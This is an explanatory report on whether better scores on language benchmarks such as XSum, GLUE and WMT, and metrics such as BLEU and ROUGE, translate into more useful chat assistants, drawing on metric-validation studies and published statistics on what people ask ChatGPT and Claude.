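# Whether better scores on language benchmarks make chat assistants more useful

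## Benchmarks, chat assistants and what usefulness means

A chat assistant is a language model that answers whatever a user types, usually over several turns. Researchers and developers compare these models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. People commonly assume that a higher score means a more useful assistant. That may be right, but there is some reason to check it, because test items differ from real requests.

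*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a news-summarisation benchmark built from BBC articles. The model receives an article and has to write one sentence on what it is about, which a program then compares with a human-written reference. In one test item, the article is about a small plane on a beach south-west of Lisbon, and the reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The references come from the articles themselves. BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author, and Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence and used it as the reference. They did so for 226,711 articles and kept 11,334 of them for testing.

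Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, found a real user's request for a travel plan in a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share. A parent is leaving London by road with a daughter on 3 April. They want to reach Nice on the 9th or 10th, stay about three days, and be in Calais on the 15th or 16th for the Eurotunnel. They will drive no more than five hours a day in an electric car that needs charging stops, and everything else is undecided. A great many different plans would satisfy this open-ended request, and no single reference text could represent them all.

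Users also change such requests as they go, which XSum can't test because each item has only one turn. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of people planning with ChatGPT, one participant objected that a draft itinerary for Japan was very general and said they had many preferences. Another, planning a trip to Yellowstone, said they disliked long hikes and that their flight landed in Salt Lake City at 10 pm.

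An assistant is useful to someone, such as the parent with the electric car, to the extent that they do what they set out to do better with it than without it, or than with another assistant. The XSum score instead measures how many words a sentence shares with the introduction to one BBC article.

### Benchmarks, task suites and system-level scores

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as test data plus a metric that a community of researchers has adopted to compare methods. An automatic metric is a formula or program that scores a text without a human judge. Before researchers used benchmarks to choose machine-learning methods, computer buyers in the 1960s and 1970s used them to choose machines, running standard programs on several before purchasing one. From the mid-1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency,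 sponsored contests in speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who scored the entries. Those contests had narrow practical aims, so it was fairly clear what a high-scoring system would be useful for.

A task suite is several benchmarks reported together, often as one average. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tests of English sentence understanding. The model decides whether a sentence is grammatical in one test, whether a film review is positive in another, and whether one sentence follows from another in several more. Each test produces a system-level score, an average over all its items that ranks whole models but gives little information about any single answer. The equally weighted average of the nine test scores determines the model's place on GLUE's public leaderboard.

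GLUE's overall score weights its tests equally, even though the smallest has 146 items and the largest about 391,000. Thirteen more correct answers on the smallest test raise its accuracy by about nine points and the overall score by one, while the same gain on the largest takes roughly 35,000 more correct answers. The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, criticized this kind of average in 2012. She wrote that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or higher, and an average of the two has no clear meaning.

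In GLUE, models classify or rate sentences but don't write them. Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021) introduced a suite for text generation in *The GEM Benchmark*, with eleven datasets in 18 languages. Models summarise articles (as in the XSum dataset), describe restaurants or table cells in words, and simplify sentences. Gehrmann and colleagues warned against reducing progress to one leaderboard number, because no single metric captures the quality of a written text, and they planned to use both human and automatic evaluation.

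Researchers picked tasks for GEM and GLUE that interested them, and nobody chose the tasks as a sample of what the public would ask an assistant. Members of the GEM project proposed 35 datasets and voted on them. GLUE's creators started from 30 proposals by colleagues and filtered them partly on practical grounds, such as licensing trouble or complicated formats. These choices are understandable, since GEM appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

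Benchmark suites had changed by late 2026. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has nine evaluations and, according to Sebastian Raschka, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general tests at 25% each. Developers report a similar range of results. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 with a benchmark table and accounts of its software engineering, knowledge work, vision, memory and life-sciences research.

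### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

In their 1995 book *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers of the University of Cambridge distinguished intrinsic criteria, which concern a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern its function in a wider "set-up" that includes the system and the setting in which people use it. The workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* reproduces their example of a translation program. The quality of the translation is intrinsic, and the ease with which human editors can fix it is extrinsic. When the program and its editors are evaluated together as one system, the speed at which they produce finished translations is intrinsic, and the value of those translations to a reader scanning the literature is extrinsic.

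Later authors used a simpler version. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) defines intrinsic evaluation as judging a text by itself, and extrinsic evaluation as measuring how the text affects people performing a task. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation checks whether the reports are readable and correct, and an extrinsic evaluation checks whether they support adequate decisions on the platform.

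Nearly all benchmark scores are intrinsic in this sense, and usefulness is extrinsic. Scores from human judges are still intrinsic if the judges only read the answers and never act on them. Intrinsic evaluations are more common mainly for practical reasons. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) explains that academic laboratories often cannot run proper extrinsic evaluations, so researchers use intrinsic ones as an approximation, even though the two might not correlate.

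Sparck Jones thought the approximation especially poor for generic systems, which developers build for no particular task. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), she called intrinsic evaluation of such systems "of limited value" and wanted extensive extrinsic tests in a variety of environments. She added that there is no correct summary and that summaries can only be judged on their utility, which is a problem for XSum. The 1995 book went further, arguing that evaluators must tie a generic system to a task to evaluate it meaningfully.

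Sharon Walter of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who reviewed the book in 1998, disagreed. She thought evaluators could learn a good deal about the limits of a system not tied to a particular task, and perhaps about the classes of task it would suit. The disagreement applies directly to chat assistants, which are about as generic as a system can get. Today's general benchmarks rest on roughly the same hope as Walter's, which is reasonable. But it amounts to a prediction that models with certain scores will do well at certain tasks, and someone still has to check that prediction on the tasks themselves.

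### Validity

Validity is whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that a program marks by exact match with the right answer. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more doubtful when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also note that models do significantly worse on new, similar questions, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.

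"Construct validity" is the usual term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure when that quality, such as reasoning or understanding, can't be measured directly. Raji and colleagues think "general" benchmarks lack it. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world but has only a few odd collections, such as a Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They say GLUE covers one language and a small range of task formats, and doesn't systematically map the skills that understanding requires. Companies nonetheless used such scores in marketing. In January 2021, Microsoft described its model's better-than-human result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as a milestone toward general AI.

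Raji and colleagues also argue that adding more tasks would not make a benchmark general, since any dataset is finite and reflects particular choices. This seems too strong as a general rule. Opinion polls are finite too, and they support conclusions about whole countries when the pollster has sampled the population in a known way. GLUE's problem was that it had no defined population to sample from. For chat assistants, usage records (stored conversations between real users and an assistant) offer at least a rough one.

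Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only about 17% used any random sampling to choose their items, and under 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and 53.4% included some evidence that the benchmark was valid. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so these percentages may not apply to the benchmarks used in 2026.

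One common way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should converge if the tests measure the same thing, and the correlations should also separate that ability from others. But maths tests could agree perfectly without showing whether anyone gets better help with a household budget. A claim about usefulness needs predictive validity, meaning that the score predicts results outside the test.

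### Four links from score to usefulness

To get from "this model has a higher score" to "this model is a more useful assistant", four things have to hold:

1. The automatic score tracks human judgement of the same text.
2. Quality on benchmark tasks carries over to the requests that people make of assistants.
3. Better answers win users' preference.
4. Preferred answers help people achieve more.

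The conclusion can be weakly supported even if all four links hold fairly well. If each link is a correlation of 0.7 and the errors at different links are unrelated, the correlation between the first quantity and the last is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24. If the errors are related, it can be higher or lower. Even with only two links of 0.7, the correlation between the first quantity and the third can be just below zero.

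In the Stanford lecture course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, Hashimoto gives the example of asking whether someone is enjoying the lectures, with "Heck yes!" as the reference answer. A metric that counts shared words gives the wrong answer, "Heck no!", a score of 0.67 and the correct answer, "Yup", a score of 0. A model could raise its score on such a metric while its answers got worse. Researchers test whether a metric matches human judgement by collecting human ratings of the same texts and correlating them with the metric's scores, text by text or model by model. Benchmarks with a single right answer mostly avoid the problem, since a human marker would nearly always agree with the program about whether a number is correct.

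**From benchmark task to request.** This step is a bigger problem for single-answer benchmarks. Hashimoto notes that results in multiple choice, which is easy to score, often disagree with results in free text, which is more useful. The tasks themselves may also differ too much for skill to carry over. A model can be very good at summarizing BBC articles and bad at planning a drive to Nice with five hours on the road each day and stops at chargers. The planning benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues looked at mostly involved simple actions such as arranging blocks.

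Usage records show how closely benchmark tasks resemble what people ask. In training experiments, researchers train a model on benchmark tasks and check whether its answers to open-ended requests also improve. Other researchers build benchmarks from everyday requests, which brings the tasks closer to what people ask, though a judge still scores only the text.

An easier method is to correlate many models' benchmark scores with users' votes. But votes record preference, so a weak correlation could mean either that higher scores didn't make the assistants more useful or that users didn't prefer the more useful ones. A strong correlation is also hard to interpret, because larger models with more training data tend to do better at most things. Scores and votes could therefore rise together even if training on the benchmark tasks didn't help users.

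**From better answer to preferred answer.** Human preference means which of two answers a person says they like better. A parent comparing two route plans can quickly see which is longer and tidier, but finding out whether the chargers exist takes work. Hashimoto warns that ratings by random users may reflect surface-level engagement. The parent may prefer the less sound plan because it looks better. They may also dislike a plan that opens by saying the dates are impossible, even though that warning may save the holiday. Researchers can test whether people prefer better answers by checking the facts in answers that users have voted on, or by changing an answer's length and style while keeping its content and seeing whether the votes change.

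**From preferred answer to achievement.** Even if the parent picks the sounder plan, it may make no difference, because the other plan, or a map and a charging app, might have been enough to reach Nice. Only a study of people doing tasks can detect this. In the laboratory version that Resnik and Lin (2010) describe for search engines, real users get a standard task, such as finding the answers to a set of questions, and researchers measure the quality of the answers, the time taken and the users' satisfaction. Trials outside the laboratory measure the work people finish or the decisions they make. Both kinds of study need a comparison group that uses another assistant or none, and researchers should assign people to groups at random, because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't.

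## Do automatic scores agree with human judges of the same text?

From the early 2000s, researchers scored most machine-written text with two formulas, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words that a text shares with a reference text. In *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (2022), Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues reviewed the translation and summarisation papers at two leading conferences in 2021. They found that 68% of the translation papers relied on BLEU alone, and 66% of the summarisation papers used ROUGE as their only automatic metric.

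### How BLEU and ROUGE work

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The sentence "the company cut 300 jobs" has five 1-grams, which are its single words, and four 2-grams: "the company", "company cut", "cut 300" and "300 jobs". ROUGE-N, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, is in its basic form the share of the reference's n-grams that the model's text also contains:

ROUGE-N recall = (n-grams in the reference that the model's text matches) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference)

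With several references, the program adds up the top and the bottom of this fraction over all of them.

Suppose the reference is "the company cut 300 jobs". The false sentence "the company added 300 jobs" contains four of the reference's five words and gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.8, while the true sentence "three hundred staff were laid off" contains none and gets 0. Counting word pairs doesn't fix this, since the false sentence gets a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.5 and the true one still gets 0.

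Recall alone would favour very long summaries, so many papers combine it with precision, the share of the model's n-grams that are also in the reference. Another variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The false sentence scores 0.8 on these versions too.

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002, starts from precision:

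BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's translations that also occur in the references, p₂ is the same share for word pairs, and so on up to p₄ for runs of four words. The program pools these counts over the whole test. It counts each word or run at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the" gets one match out of five if the reference contains "the" once. The fourth root makes the result a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the four shares is zero.

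BP is the brevity penalty. A translation could get perfect precision by including only a few safe words, so BLEU lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the references:

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

where c is the total length of the translations and r is the total length of the references. If a model translated the jobs sentence as just "the company", every word and word pair would match. But c would be 2 and r would be 5, so BP would be e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

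The false jobs sentence has a p₁ of 0.8 and a p₂ of 0.5, but no run of three words matches, so its BLEU score on its own is 0. The true sentence "The company axed 300 jobs" gets exactly the same score on every formula above, so the 0 doesn't reflect the factual error.

More reference translations would help, since one of them might contain "axed". Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that BLEU's designers intended it for several references per sentence, but that researchers in recent years have used only one.

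### Measuring agreement for whole systems and single texts

A metric that misjudges one text may still be useful, because a test has hundreds or thousands of items and the errors may cancel out. Researchers therefore measure agreement at two levels. For whole systems, they average each model's metric scores and its human ratings, then correlate the two averages across models. For single texts, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes correlating the metric scores and human ratings of different models' summaries of the same article, then averaging these correlations over all articles.

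Automatic scores can agree closely with human judges on a system's overall quality but poorly on single texts, because random errors shrink when scores are averaged over many texts. Averaging doesn't shrink errors that always favour the same kind of system.

Two correlation coefficients are common. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

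where xᵢ is model i's metric score, zᵢ is its human rating, and x̄ and z̄ are the means over all models. Kendall's τ ignores distances and only counts pairs of models. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, define it as

τ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the metric and the judges put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs that tie only on the metric, and U is the number that tie only in the human ratings. Five models make ten pairs, so if the orders match for eight pairs and differ for two, τ is 0.6. A τ of 0 means the metric agrees with the judges no more often than chance would.

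### Translation and text written from data

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Ehud Reiter treats BLEU as a stand-in for the outcome people care about, worth using only if studies have shown that it predicts that outcome. Doctors sometimes use a similar stand-in for AIDS drugs, judging them by how far they lower the amount of virus in the blood, because waiting to see whether patients live longer takes years. In June 2017, Reiter searched the main archive of language-processing papers and collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Each correlation covered at least five systems, or five texts when single texts were compared. Following a German institute that assesses medical treatments, Reiter called a correlation high if it was at least 0.85, medium if it was at least 0.70 and low if it was below that.

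Most correlations with human judgments were medium or high for whole translation systems, but those for single translations were poor. In natural language generation, which includes programs that turn weather data into written forecasts, correlations were poor for both systems and single texts. This may be partly because the same data can be presented in many orders. According to one paper Reiter cites, BLEU unfairly lowers the score of a text that places its adverbs differently from the reference.

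Results also varied a lot within a single task. Every year from 2007 to 2016, people ranked systems that translated news from German into English at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The correlation between these rankings and BLEU scores was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English into German, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low correlations up to 2012 may come from strong rule-based systems, which work from hand-written rules and tended to get low BLEU scores.

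A high correlation can also be misleading, because a few very bad systems may produce most of it. Mathur and colleagues examined the 2019 WMT data, in which annotators rated translations from 0 to 100, typically with 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. They divided each system's distance from the median human rating by a robust measure of the usual spread, and removed any system for which the result was above 2.5. For English to German, this removed two of 22 systems, and BLEU's Pearson correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for another metric, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 for English to German, because its scores had separated one very bad system from the others but did not help rank the rest.

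Outliers don't always inflate a metric's correlation with human judgments. Without them, BLEU's correlation for English to Finnish barely changed (0.97 to 0.94), and for Gujarati to English it rose from 0.83 to 0.97, because most metrics had scored the outlier too high. It is also unclear whether metrics get worse as translations get better, as an earlier analysis of the same data had suggested, because a correlation over four systems of similar quality is mostly noise. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the judges on the systems in places two to five but had a correlation of −1 with them for the top four.

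Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one, so Mathur and colleagues examined 1,362 pairs of systems across all the languages. Most papers report gains of one or two points on BLEU, which usually runs from 0 to 100. Gains of that size matched a real improvement in the human ratings only about half the time. Even among pairs three to five points apart, the judges rated about a quarter as similar in quality. Some of these pairs may differ in ways that a few thousand ratings can't detect, so the true error rate could be lower. But a researcher who sees a one-point gain has little reason to believe that readers would notice it.

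### Summarisation systems with similar scores

Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that the average reported gain on the CNN/DailyMail news benchmark was half a ROUGE-1 point on a 100-point scale. Studies that validate ROUGE, however, compare systems from several years of research, whose scores can be five or ten points apart. A metric can do well in such a study just by correctly ranking the systems that are far apart.

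Deutsch and colleagues used two collections of human judgements, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. In each, people had judged 100 summaries per system for how well they covered the important content. Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs less than half a point apart, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ranked the two systems in the same order as the human judges in 54% of pairs.

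The exact figures are uncertain, partly because SummEval has only 120 pairs. About a fifth of them are that close, so the 0.08 is based on roughly 24 pairs. The human rankings would also change if researchers drew a fresh sample of 100 articles. The new ranking would have a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85 with the old one, and close pairs would be the most likely to swap places. Some of ROUGE's apparent errors are therefore probably due to errors in the human ranking. Deutsch and colleagues say that definite conclusions may be difficult, and they ask for more judgements of close pairs. This uncertainty makes little difference to someone reading a leaderboard, because neither the scores nor the available judgements can distinguish such close systems.

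### News summaries that readers liked

Half-point gains are a hard test for any metric. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports a more worrying result, because the scores were far apart and ranked the models contrary to human judgement. The study compared three models. BRIO had the best published scores on CNN/DailyMail and XSum after training on each benchmark's own summaries. T0 had trained on many tasks, including these two benchmarks. GPT-3, in a version with instruction tuning (further training on instructions and good answers), had not trained on either benchmark as far as Goyal and colleagues knew. They asked it to summarise each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one.

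For the human test, Goyal and colleagues collected 100 new articles from each broadcaster, all from spring 2022, so that no model could have seen them in training. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The researchers then computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each benchmark's test set.

| Model | Voted best, new CNN articles | ROUGE-L, CNN test set | Voted best, new BBC articles | ROUGE-L, XSum test set |
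|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

BRIO's ROUGE-L score on XSum was twice GPT-3's, yet for 56% of the BBC articles, a majority of judges called BRIO's summary the worst. Researchers had generally trusted gaps of five points or more, but this 20-point gap favored the system that judges rated lower.

The votes and the scores come from different articles, which matters most for the BBC result. BRIO was trained on XSum's articles, which lack their opening sentences, and it produced very poor output about 30% of the time when given complete articles. Goyal and colleagues repaired these cases by picking another of BRIO's candidate summaries or by removing the article's first sentence, but the resulting summaries often contained factual errors. BRIO may therefore have lost some votes for a reason unrelated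 to ROUGE. But a person who wants a summary has the whole article, so the benchmark score was still a bad guide to ordinary use. GPT-3 also won on the CNN articles, where this problem doesn't arise.

T0 scored above GPT-3 on the three benchmarks whose summaries it had trained on, and below GPT-3 on Newsroom, the only one of the four it had not trained on. This suggests that the scores reflected how closely a model matched the style of the reference summaries. A model that has learned that style shares more words with the references, whether or not readers like the style.

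In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) compared the benchmarks' own reference summaries with summaries from ten language models and two specially trained summarisers. They used 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had three crowdworkers rate each summary. The crowdworkers marked whether the summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. On XSum, 37% of ratings marked the references as faithful, compared with 97% for the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, which was given no examples. The references averaged 3.00 for relevance and the model averaged 4.28.

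The XSum references probably score so badly on faithfulness because each one is the opening sentence removed from its article, and that sentence often contains a name or number that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Models learn from these references to include unsupported details too. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-3 five of them as examples, its faithfulness dropped from 0.97 to 0.77.

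ROUGE-L scores are unreliable when the references are bad. On XSum, the correlation (τ) between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27, so models with higher scores tended to be slightly less faithful. The correlation was 0.30 for relevance, but 0.71 for coherence, where the references were decent. On CNN/DailyMail, whose references are better, the correlation with relevance was 0.72. ROUGE-L still ranked the specially trained summarisers too high on CNN/DailyMail, but among the language models, a lead of more than five points usually went with better human ratings. ROUGE-L works tolerably when the references are good and the models write in similar ways, and XSum met neither condition by 2022.

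### Learned metrics and language models as judges

Newer metrics are designed to compare meaning instead of words. BERTScore and YiSi-1 turn words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and match the vectors between translation and reference. Words with similar meanings in context have similar vectors, so "axed" can count as a near match for "cut". COMET uses a model trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. More recently, researchers have used a general language model to grade the translation.

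WMT tests automatic translation metrics against human ratings every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems each. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0% ("broken") to 100% ("perfect"). For whole systems, a metric's agreement score was roughly the share of system pairs that it put in the same order as the human ratings, adjusted for how certain those ratings were. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a control program that saw the source text but not the translation scored 0.509.

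GPT-4.1 scored highest, averaging 0.849 over the 14 language pairs with references, just ahead of a metric built on OpenAI's o3 at 0.846. Claude 4 scored 0.833, YiSi-1 0.791, BLEU 0.770 and COMET-22 0.709. GPT-4.1 did better than BLEU, a word-counting formula from 2002, but not enormously so. It got about 15 in every hundred pairwise comparisons wrong, while BLEU got about 23 wrong.

The order was nearly reversed for single passages. YiSi-1 came first with 0.558, followed by chrF (which counts shared runs of letters) with 0.554, BLEU with 0.543, GPT-4.1 with 0.489 and Claude 4 with 0.352. This surprised Lavie and colleagues because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They point out that the 2025 texts were longer, deliberately difficult and fewer per language, and that the languages were more varied. They don't claim to have explained the result, and another year's data could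 well look different.

Another weakness of learned metrics is that developers can optimise for them. For example, a translation system can generate many candidates and keep the one a metric scores highest. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that do this, and said the human ranking would replace it. The warning seems justified, because when Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that had optimised for metrics, COMET-22's agreement with the judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed.

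Earlier language models also varied in how well they agreed with human ratings of single texts. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared their ratings with human ones. On English-to-German translations from WMT 2020, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, while a single human rater would reach about 0.81. On WMT 2023, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.22. Using models to grade assistants' open-ended answers raises further problems.

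WMT met again in Budapest in October 2026, with newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among its planned baselines. The lead task in WMT (2026) was finding individual errors, which requires a metric to mark the faulty words and classify each error as minor or major. According to the programme on Machine Translate, the findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so good automatic judges may no longer require the largest commercial models.

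### What can be said for the scores

BLEU's inventors wanted a quick way for developers to weed out bad ideas, and Reiter thinks the evidence supports this use for translation. In the 2019 WMT data, the usual reference-based metrics generally correlated above 0.8 with human ratings across all systems, and BLEU made fewer errors as the gap between two systems grew. Large gaps in ROUGE have mostly ranked summarisers correctly too, at least among the pre-2022 systems that Deutsch and colleagues studied. They add that small gains could still be worth something in aggregate. Not every half-point improvement is real, but if the scores are even slightly better than chance, years of such improvements should produce better systems.

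This is a fair defence, and it explains how translation improved so much while most researchers relied on a crude formula. But it depends on the systems being similar in kind. Scores were too low for rule-based translators around 2010 and for GPT-3 in 2022, and in both cases the other systems had learned from texts much like the references. A five-point gain is therefore more trustworthy when a developer compares two versions of one model than when a buyer compares two assistants with different writing styles.

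Human judges also disagree with each other. In Goyal and colleagues' study, all three judges agreed that GPT-3's summary was best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% of the CNN articles at least one judge put BRIO first. Crowdworkers can also miss errors. Kasai and colleagues looked at texts that crowdworkers and experts had rated very differently. In one article, the football manager Arsène Wenger doesn't know exactly why Alexis Sánchez chose Arsenal over Liverpool. A fluent summary stated that Wenger didn't know whether Sánchez had decided to join at all, and the crowdworkers rated it much higher than the experts did. When a third person re-judged a sample of such cases, the verdicts mostly matched the experts'. For the summaries, that person was the paper's first author, so the check wasn't independent, but the mistake about Wenger is clear. A metric that agrees closely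 with crowdworkers may therefore miss the same errors they do.

### Reading a text and using it

Even expert judges in these studies only read the texts. One of the CNN articles in Goyal and colleagues' study was about American mortgage rates. BRIO's summary gave the average rate for a 30-year loan, 5.09%, and the week it applied to. GPT-3's summary described rates as slightly down but still well above last year's, with many buyers struggling and more increases likely. Someone browsing the news might well prefer GPT-3's version, but someone about to call a bank would have to open the article to find the rate. Overall, BRIO's CNN summaries had more names, dates and percentages per hundred words than GPT-3's, so votes from people browsing may have counted against the summaries most useful to some readers.

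Of the 34 papers Reiter reviewed, only one compared BLEU scores for whole systems with how well people did a task using the text. In that 2008 study, Anja Belz and Albert Gatt tested programs that write referring expressions, the phrases that identify which object is meant. Every correlation between BLEU and task performance was low or negative. Because this was a single study of very short texts, trials with readers of longer texts are a better guide. None of the 34 papers looked at people using a system in their own work or daily life.

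## What people ask assistants, compared with what benchmarks contain

A benchmark score would matter little to an assistant's users if it came from tasks they never asked for, even if it always agreed with human judges. Researchers and companies have published several counts of real requests since 2022, and these requests look quite different from the tasks in most benchmarks.

### Early prompts and shared conversations

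*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes prompts that customers typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Contractors sorted the prompts by use. Generation, such as writing a short story, made up 45.6% of them, and brainstorming, such as listing ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, made up 11.2%. Chat accounted for 8.4%, rewriting for 6.6%, and summarisation, the task in XSum, for 4.2%. Classification and question answering, which dominated research benchmarks at the time, together made up 18.5%.

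These shares describe people trying out a model more than daily use. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products, removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. A company that sent the same classification instruction with a million different product reviews would hardly have shown up in the data. The team collected the prompts to train models, which it also compared with models trained on benchmark tasks.

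In 2023, Siru Ouyang and colleagues compared user requests directly with datasets. They took about 51,000 ChatGPT conversations that users of a browser extension had uploaded and split the long ones, which gave them 94,145 samples. GPT-4 wrote a topic and a task label for each sample. This produced 13,783 different task labels, and the researchers merged those that meant the same thing. Three graduate students checked 100 samples and found no label completely wrong, though some were only partly right.

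Writing help made up 21.3% of the samples and coding help 19.9%. Six less familiar tasks made up almost a quarter: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%). Almost all the users asked for free-form text. For comparison, the team labelled 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data and models. More than two-thirds of them were for question answering or text classification, and over 80% drew on Wikipedia or news.

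The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. It counts every dataset once, so an obscure collection of labelled film reviews has the same weight as a benchmark that every developer reports. It also includes only the 2,911 datasets that had a suitable licence. For coding, a fifth of the requests, the team thought existing benchmarks fitted fairly well, since users often wanted a program written or debugged.

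### ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated pipeline sorted the messages by topic. Three topics made up nearly 80% of them: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). Tutoring and teaching, part of practical guidance, accounted for about a tenth of all messages. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

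Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, compared with about 20% in the shared conversations of 2023. Some of this difference may be a real change, because ChatGPT's early users were more technical. But people who install an extension to publish their chats are probably not typical users, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide even to what the public asked for that year.

The newest figures run to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help is down to 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that one message in five is a request for information, and about as many are requests for help with writing. Requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% by August (OpenAI, *From asking to doing*, 2026), and a text-only benchmark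 can't cover those.

These shares come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers accounts that individuals manage and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represent business and technical use. Coding makes up a quarter of the weight in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, more than five times its share of these messages. That weight seems far too high for someone who mostly wants recipes and travel plans, but it may suit a software company, whose use doesn't appear in these figures.

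Sampling error is small for the main shares. According to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, the company samples 100,000 messages each month. If the messages were independent, the 95% margin of error on a share of 28.1% would be about 0.3 percentage points, or about 4 points for a breakdown with only 500 messages. Differences between releases are a bigger worry. According to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study found that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%, while Southern notes a smaller increase in the new data.

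Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* sorts conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products by what the user gets from them. The most common results are explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Travel itineraries are among the most common personal plans.

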